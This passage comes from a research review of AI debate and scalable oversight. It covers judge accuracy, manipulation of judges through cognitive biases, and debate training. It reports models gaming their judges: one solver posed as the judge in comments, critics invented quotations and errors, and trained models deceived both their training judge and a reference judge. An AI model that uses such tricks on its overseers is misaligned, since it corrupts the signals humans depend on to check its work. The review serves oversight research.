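| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4, could be chance | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, could be chance | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. A simpler prompt halved the larger Qwen pair's gain, to 7.3 points, because it improved the judge's performance without a critic.

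Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections. If a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, for example, the judge should trace the program on that input. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present.

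Because the study has only five pairs, and both conditions fail together, it can't show which condition matters more or whether a third difference explains both. The same researchers' follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics problems and describes the condition more simply as a minimum level of ability in the judge. That fits *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which reports that judges with greater general capability did better in debates over TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

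The critic's opening statement accounted for all of the improvement. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6 per cent of the verdicts in the pairs that improved, so the benefit may not come from debate. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that the set-up sounded more like a grader with extra support than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial. The critic could endorse the solution and was not rewarded for misleading the judge. The study is good evidence that an honest second opinion helps a judge who can check it, but it provides little evidence about how the judge would cope with a critic trying to win.

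### People and models as judges

In the 2024 story experiments, debate raised the accuracy of both people and models by 28 percentage points compared with judging unaided. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, people and models responded very differently.

The study covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three short turns each. About half of the 507 human participants began with a false general view of the subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again.

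| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. In consultancy, people went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent while becoming more confident, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

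The headline result for people is weaker than it looks. Their accuracy started below 50 per cent, so random guessing after the debate would have raised it to about 50. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, guessing could still produce 57.6 per cent. Chance could also explain the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy. Better evidence comes from a further group, who read debates and then discussed them with others. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent before the discussion began. Across both groups, 61 per cent of people were right after reading a debate, which would be hard to explain by guessing.

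In another version, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which could also be due to chance. Because this is close to 57.6 per cent, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the margin of error on the comparison is about 14 points in either direction.

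The model judges probably gained less because their training had already covered most of the facts. A judge that starts at 92 per cent has little room to improve and could get worse. In the story debates, neither people nor models could have learned the answer beforehand. The difference in the later study may therefore come more from the judges' prior knowledge than from how people and models reason.

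To give the models something to learn, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a true or false general belief about the subject. The results still varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50 to 60 per cent overall, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13 to 8 per cent when it was assigned a false belief. These figures are hard to interpret because the models were told both to answer from their assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that did not change its answer might have been following the first instruction.

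Confidence is a better guide to accuracy in people than in models. In the 2024 story debates, people who were at least 75 per cent sure were right 94 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident. Swapping the order of the two answers sometimes reversed its verdict while its confidence stayed above 98 per cent. In Carro and colleagues' study, people's accuracy rose from 61 to 74 per cent when the researchers kept only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer using human judges could therefore leave out low-confidence verdicts, but would then have fewer to train on.

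### Panels of judges

Majority voting can cancel out independent mistakes, but only if each judge is right more often than not. Three independent judges who are each right 61 per cent of the time reach a correct majority verdict 66 per cent of the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time.

Carro and colleagues found a similar result with people. They grouped participants' individual verdicts into panels and counted votes, giving more weight to confident judges. The panels were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debates and 65.3 per cent afterwards, the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people. Without the weighting, the figures were 43.1 and 62.5 per cent. The researchers calculated both sets of figures from participants who had already taken part in the other conditions, so they are not independent confirmation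 that debate works. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before the discussion and 62 per cent after it.

Voting did not help panels of identical models, and increasing the panels from three models to seven made no reliable difference, probably because the models made the same mistakes. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, however, taking the majority of several verdicts from the same model raised accuracy in debate by four points, because some of the judge's errors were random. It slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy, where the errors were more consistent.

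Discussion among identical models could lower accuracy. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three to agree, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Models in the minority changed sides 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those in the majority. When the panel didn't have to agree, models in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (26 per cent) than a wrong one (18 per cent). In panels of different models with different assigned personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion among seven models raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. The study changed the models and personas together, so it can't show which made the difference.

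### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Debate should favour the truth if lying makes a model less persuasive. Most experiments treat defending a wrong answer as lying, but a model might believe the wrong answer and be no less persuasive when defending it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lying from being wrong with 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They treated a stance as a model's belief if the model chose it consistently, including when they reworded the question.

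All four models tested won more debates when defending a stance they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated those that went against a model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. So an argument can apparently look better on its own and still be less likely to win.

The debaters may have won more often when defending their own beliefs simply because the judge shared many of them, rather than because they argued better. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it chose the same side of a question in 78 to 86 per cent of repeated trials, whoever was arguing and however they argued. A better test would use human judges whose opinions the researchers had measured beforehand.

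When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model and let the model choose which side to argue, it often chose the judge's side over its own. In training, a debater might therefore defend the answer it expects the judge to like, even if it is more persuasive when it argues for what it believes.

### Manipulation with an opponent present

None of the experiments so far tried to find the judge's weaknesses and exploit them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues did so in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), using four detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The debaters had the same evidence and instructions not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

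- anchoring on an early impression
- verbosity, which makes the argument longer
- jargon, which makes it sound expert
- fallacies, such as false dilemmas or misrepresenting the opponent

They applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. They left the opponent's speeches unchanged. Each of 369 people then read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

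Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would have won half of its debates without manipulation would have won about 59 per cent with it. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, and the study was too small to rank them. The verbose arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not have come from length alone.

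The researchers selected the debates in advance by showing each one to six model judges. They kept a debate only if the manipulation moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and moved none away, and otherwise generated a new version. The result therefore overstates how much an arbitrary piece of jargon or padding would sway people, but it may be a fair guide to what a debater could achieve by testing its arguments on models first. That process resembles best-of-N, and the arguments selected for their effect on models also influenced people.

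Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified the biased side. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the bias may have protected them, or people who already distrusted a speaker may have been quicker to call that speaker biased. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave only other reasons. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest testing whether checklists that direct judges to such evidence would help.

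Speaking order had an even larger apparent effect. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty between the two pairs. In the 2025 study of beliefs, by contrast, when speakers took turns, the model judge strongly favoured whoever spoke second and so had the last word. Developers can avoid depending on either result by randomizing the order for each question.

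### How debate can help and still be exploitable

Manipulation can leave judges' average accuracy unchanged. Suppose judges are right in 60 per cent of debates, and a trick raises a debater's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points. Judges are then right 68.6 per cent of the time when the truthful side uses it and 51.4 per cent when the lying side does. If each side uses it equally often, the average is still 60 per cent. A researcher who reported only that figure would see debate beat consultancy by as much as before and wouldn't notice that the trick worked. A debater rewarded for winning would still have a reason to use it.

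Whether tricking the judge or telling the truth wins more debates depends on how discerning the judge is. If judges pick the correct side in a share c of debates, a debater as skilled as its opponent wins c of the time when it is right and 1 − c when it is wrong. Being right therefore raises its win rate by 2c − 1. The table gives this figure for human judges in three of the studies.

| What people judged | Verdicts that were right | Extra wins from defending the correct answer |
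|---|---|---|
| Stories with certified quotations | 88% | 76 points |
| Scientific and technological claims | 61% | 22 points |
| Detective mysteries | about 52% | about 4 points |

In the detective debates, being right helped a debater about half as much as a manipulation that gained 8.6 points. That comparison is rough, because it rests on four stories and on an innocent suspect the researchers had chosen for looking guilty to most readers. But it shows that debate is most vulnerable when judges can barely tell who is right, because a debater then gains more from manipulation than from being right. Developers most want help with questions of this kind. With certified quotations, a debater would gain far more from switching to the correct answer than from a manipulation of that size.

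A debater can also be both accurate and manipulative. One that already defends the correct answer can win more often by adding jargon, so training could reward manipulation even when it also rewards accuracy. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out and leave the judge about as accurate as before. But the debaters would still have become more manipulative, which would matter once people heard only one of them.

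## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

The debaters in those experiments were not trained to win. During training, a debater has thousands of attempts to learn what persuades its judge, whether that is better evidence or a more forceful tone. Training debaters this way is the most direct test of whether persuasion can serve as a training signal, and researchers have done it only a few times.

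### The first successful attempt

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model, defended assigned answers to questions about short stories that they could read but the judge could not. The researchers had the model write two versions of a speech, played out the rest of the debate from each, and used preference optimization to favour the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's answer. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they had first trained on people's verdicts because the original version sided with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time.

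The trained debater won an estimated 67 per cent of debates against other versions of itself from the same training run, compared with 31 per cent for the starting model. The judge was right four percentage points more often when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the starting model did. The researchers also trained a consultant, which argued without an opponent. After training, the judge accepted the consultant's answer more often (50 per cent of the time, up from 36) but was no more accurate.

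The trained debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than the starting model. The trained consultant quoted about 70 per cent fewer, though the drop was barely statistically significant, and its second speech mostly repeated quotations from its first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a new judge, an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, apparently because they had learned what worked on the training judge.

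Rebuttal contributed little. The researchers also had the judge read consultants' speeches in pairs, with these results averaged over all stages of training:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, scored separately | 72% |
| The same two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, helped the judge as much as two-turn debates, so most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent also mattered during training, because an unsupported claim looks weak beside one supported by a quotation.

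### Training with and without a critic

Those debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training a model to win also teaches it to find correct answers. Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that chose its own answers to hard competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, and from then on the judge was supervising a stronger model.

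They compared four kinds of training:

- **One player.** The solver writes a solution and earns the share of the judge's eight votes that go its way.
- **Two turns.** A critic comments on the solution before the vote and earns the remaining share.
- **Three turns.** The solver also replies to the critic before the vote, and earns the same reward for both of its turns.
- **RLVR.** The solver earns 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

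One model played both solver and critic under different instructions. It reasoned privately before each turn, and the judge saw only the finished text.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between an answer being correct and the judge accepting it. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the MCC starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.39 if the wrong answers become more convincing. Kenton and colleagues treat such a fall as the sign of reward hacking. But the MCC also falls to 0.48 in the example where the model solves more problems, so a small decline is weak evidence of reward hacking.

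Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Accuracy rose at first and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC held steady for much longer.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 72.6% | Falls |
| Two-turn debate | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| RLVR | 77.3% | Levels off |

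Debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge alone (one-player) and training on the answer key (RLVR), a gain of two percentage points. This result is based on four debate runs, three one-player runs and one RLVR run. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87 per cent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

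The lack of a later collapse matters more than the higher peak, because the researchers needed the answer key to find the peaks. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop and could easily train past the best point.

The one-player solver learned to write comments posing as the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did so in about 90 per cent of its solutions. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

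The solver that faced a critic didn't develop the same habits, but it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which convinced the judge, and to quibble over the wording of problems, which rarely won a majority of the votes. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded only when the solver lost.

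Kenton and colleagues also checked for the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to refute lies once nobody tells any. They paired solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. They saw no clear cycling, and both sides seemed to have stopped improving by about 40 per cent of the way through training.

Tricks that work on a judge may carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A model trained on the answer key earned much more reward on the problems it practised than on new ones. The gap was far smaller for models trained on the judge's votes, even when the researchers cut the number of practice problems to a fifth. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while the mathematics differs. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could affect a model's behaviour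 on many others.

Two simpler remedies did worse than plain one-player training. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the decline steeper.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

A future overseer may be much less able to solve the task than this judge was. To simulate this, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. With each added turn, from one to three, the weakened judge stayed reliable for longer and the solver became more accurate. With three turns, the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge had produced with two. The normal judge gained nothing from a third turn.

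In two-turn debates with the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. In three-turn debates, the solver answered such attacks with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. These replies still helped the judge, perhaps because they drew attention back to the mathematics.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" in its solution. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This happened with and without a critic, so the improvement came from the judge's reward rather than from debate in particular. The critic did, however, again keep the judge reliable for longer.

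With the weakened judge, they also instructed the critic to push for the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing errors until the end of training, and the judge believed it, but the solver's peak accuracy hardly fell. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. The critic was misleading the judge on instruction, and they have not yet tested a model that has learned in training to mislead habitually.

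### Why the critic needed a word limit

The main result depends on limiting the length of critiques. In the successful runs, the critic lost reward if it exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

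Even short critiques contained what Kenton and colleagues describe as silly attempts to sway the judge, such as demands in capital letters that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic" flaw. They attribute the critic's advantage to speaking second. The critic can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to write a solution that will withstand any attack.

A 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error to a weak judge. The developer has to weigh that against the risk that a critic with more room can persuade the judge of false claims.

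In a side experiment with an answer key and a solver that no longer changed, Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding the critic for the truth. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying each solution correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. It could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers don't know whether the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or too attached to its first impression. Either way, a judge like this one limits what any honest critic can achieve.

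### Better answers from worse verdicts

A concurrent experiment by another team appears to contradict the main result. The team trained Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver improved more with a critic than without one, though less than with an answer key. But the judge got worse, and in a four-turn version it rejected many more correct solutions after the first 50 steps of training.

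The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Even so, the solver kept getting more accurate.

The evidence is preliminary because the reported curves come from a single random seed and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the one-player baseline. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the solver did about equally well under every kind of training. Kenton and colleagues also think the problems were too easy for Qwen, which could solve most of them before training, and that this is why the team handicapped it by tightly limiting its reasoning.

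The two experiments are easier to reconcile if one separates the accuracy of the solver's answers, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts and the honesty of the critic. Suppose a solver is right 80 per cent of the time, and its critic switches from fair comments to indiscriminate attacks (the acceptance rates are invented):

| Critic | Correct answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | t − f | Verdicts that are right |
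|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 78% |
| Harsh | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 43% |

The harsh critic leaves the judge less accurate than a coin toss, but a correct answer is still six times as likely as a wrong one to win approval. Training compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem, so a general fall in approval cancels out and only the difference between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers matters. That difference has halved, so the solver still learns to give correct answers, but more slowly. If the critic became so effective that the judge rejected everything, the difference would be zero and the solver would learn nothing.

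The same figures explain why the critic turns harsh. Its reward rises by

a × (fall in t) + (1 − a) × (fall in f),

where a is the solver's accuracy. In the example, that is 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 from correct answers and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 from wrong ones. Nearly all of the critic's extra reward comes from talking the judge out of correct answers. The better the solver gets, the fewer real errors there are to expose and the more a critic stands to gain from inventing them. This may be part of the reason why spurious attacks took over on the easier problems.

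Whether a dishonest critic matters depends on what the developer wants from the training. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They accept that the critic may lie as long as the solver ends up correct and well behaved, and they compare the critic to a defence attorney who must make the strongest case whatever the facts.

That position has two weak points. First, the critic and the solver in their experiment are the same model, so the model users would get has also practised bluffing. Wei and colleagues found that models that learned to fabricate evidence in a courtroom game also fabricated more in other tasks. Nobody has checked whether something similar happens here. Second, Kenton and colleagues also suggest that developers could sometimes run the full debate after training to catch bad behaviour, and a critic that attacks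 everything would be useless for that.

### Does the critic have to learn?

If a trained critic tends to cheat, a developer might prefer an untrained one. Arcadia Alignment, an AI oversight research group, studied this in 2026 using best-of-N in place of training. The researchers took 28 questions from sets of programming problems, visual puzzles with coloured grids, and mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge then gave the probability that the solution was correct.

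With all the scores in hand, the researchers could calculate what would happen if each side picked its most successful attempts. If a pool contains N solutions and the judge ranks one of them rth from the bottom, best-of-n picks it with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top one has an 18 per cent chance of being picked, instead of 2 per cent. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, gives the chance that the critic picks its most damaging critique. The researchers could therefore put pressure on each side separately.

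Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered the solver's accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, much as an untrained critic helped the judge in some pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Selecting the critic's most damaging attacks made almost no further difference to accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. Giving the solver more room to think beat debate on the Lean proofs but not on the other two sets.

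In one of the group's examples, a critique led the judge to the correct verdict through a wrong calculation. A faulty program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point in a network. The simplest case where the formula fails is a hub with two tips, for which it gives 6. The true answer is 5: one step out from the hub, one step back, and then three on average to reach the other tip. One critique worked through that case but wrongly agreed with the 6, which left the judge 59 per cent sure that the program was right. A more successful critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's confidence in the program dropped to zero.

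A follow-up analysis from the same project suggests that extra critiques help mainly because averaging a solution's scores across many ordinary critiques gives a steadier estimate of its quality. This averaging had a large effect on accuracy, while picking the harshest critique made little difference in most settings.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary experiments, training a solver against a fixed critic worked no better than having no critic, so they inferred that the two must learn together. The length of training may explain the difference, because a solver in reinforcement learning can spend many steps learning what gets past a particular critic, which best-of-N doesn't allow. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and says its small sample could also have missed a modest benefit from stronger critics.

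A later version of the hidden-pixel game, by a different team, gives a further clue about what an opponent contributes. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 squares. Irving and colleagues had compared debate only with randomly chosen pixels, but this team compared it with a lone consultant that named a class and chose the squares to support it. The team calculated the players' moves exactly and varied how well they played by making them choose at random among their best options. The number of options ranged from one, which gives perfect play, to all of them, which gives random play.

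When the judge had learned only from random squares, the consultant named the wrong class more often as it played better. Its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points between random and perfect play across six versions of the image sets. Accuracy in debate stayed roughly level, but was never more than three points better than averaging the judge's opinion over random squares. When the team trained the judge on the kind of evidence each game produced, debate no longer had a clear advantage over the consultant. On handwritten digits, a judge that knew the players' claims reached about 94 per cent accuracy with either a consultant or a two-turn debate.

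In that game, the opponent kept the other player from showing the rare squares that fooled the judge, but added little once the judge had learned to allow for them. The game contains no spoken arguments, so it leaves out much of what debate is supposed to offer. Still, its result fits the mathematics results, where the critic's clearest effect was to stop a decline.

### When prover-estimator training failed

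Prover-estimator debate, described earlier, came with a proof that dishonest arguments give a debater no advantage. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play it. They used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about long stories. The prover broke an answer into subclaims, and the estimator gave each one a probability. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge and checked the final subclaim.

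The researchers trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). An estimator that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The estimator never improved reliably. In a sample debate, its probabilities stayed close to 50 per cent even though it could read the story. The prover's average reward remained near or below zero, and its behaviour barely changed during training. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

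Guan and Hou stress that this doesn't refute the theory. They argue that the failure is structural, meaning that a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training never reaches. That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it, because the prover hardly changed and so didn't respond to the game's incentives. The models were weak, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The models that checked the final subclaims also gave inconsistent verdicts. The experiment shows that a language model doesn't automatically meet the theorem's requirements, such as stable arguments and a well-calibrated estimator.

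### Training for explanations people can check

A developer can train a model to write solutions that a weaker system can check, instead of adding a critic. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a reason to do this even when an answer key is available. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes. Training can therefore make people worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones even when the model isn't rewarded for convincing a judge.

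Their remedy was a game in several rounds:

1. A small verifier learns from the answer key to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. A larger model learns two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from both roles, and the game repeats.

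Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people got faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Solutions that convinced the small verifier, whether for good or bad reasons, thus had a similar effect on people. The game worked with verifiers that had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that people found hard to check.

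Kirchner and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover reached about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only on correct answers. They avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution, without changing the answer, so that a verifier can check it.

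In Kim and Lee's test with small models, the rewritten solutions were 56.9 per cent correct, against 57.0 per cent for the solver alone and 22.3 per cent for an ordinary prover-verifier game. The ordinary game may have scored lower partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, so their result shows only that rewriting preserved accuracy.

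Unlike debate with a fixed judge, both games use an answer key to train the verifier. They suit a developer who has answers for some problems and hopes the clear style will carry over to the rest.

### Tasks with no answer key

Kenton and colleagues could tell how well their debates worked only by checking them against an answer key that the training didn't use. When accuracy collapsed, they realized that the critic was hacking the judge and needed a word limit. In open-ended research, a developer would see only the votes, and an even split between solver and critic doesn't prove that either is behaving well. The developer could tune the rules on mathematics and carry them over, but a word limit that suits explaining an error in algebra may not suit explaining why a summary of a long document is misleading.

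Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful model that is kept out of training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give reason for caution. They trained small models without a critic on general requests that have no checkable answer, and used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. When the training judge scored responses without reasoning first, ordinary reward hacking followed, with the training judge's scores rising while the reference judge's fell.

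When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the reference judge's scores rose as well. With enough training, the models had learned to deceive both judges rather than give better answers, even though the reference judge's instructions warned against such tricks. Their outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judged, a trained Llama model with eight billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time.

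This set-up made deception easier to transfer because the reasoning judges had learned to imitate the reference judge. The success with GPT-4.1 suggests that the problem extends beyond this set-up. A stronger model can reveal some kinds of hacking, but its approval doesn't prove that the model being judged has become more accurate.

Debate may also work unusually well in mathematics, because a critic can point to a line of algebra and the judge can check it. A claim that a report gives a fair picture may offer nothing so definite to check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it substantially harder to separate sound reasoning from plausible or flattering arguments on subjective tasks. Programming falls between the two. A critic can show that a program fails by naming an input that breaks it, but has no such test to show that working code is hard to maintain.

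Mathematics made the judge's job harder in one respect, because the judge had to vote on the final answer, not the reasoning. If the critic found a real mistake in the working, the judge still had to determine whether the answer was right anyway, which could mean solving the problem alone. Where the reasoning is what matters, as in a safety argument or a literature review, finding the mistake could settle the question.

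The experiments that trained debaters also didn't use human judges. Arnesen and colleagues used a judge model trained on human verdicts, and the others used ordinary language models. Only Kirchner and colleagues showed people solutions from a model trained in such a game, and they tested primary-school mathematics. No one has measured how often people accept wrong answers from a debate-trained solver working without a critic, which is how Kenton and colleagues intend developers to use the solver.
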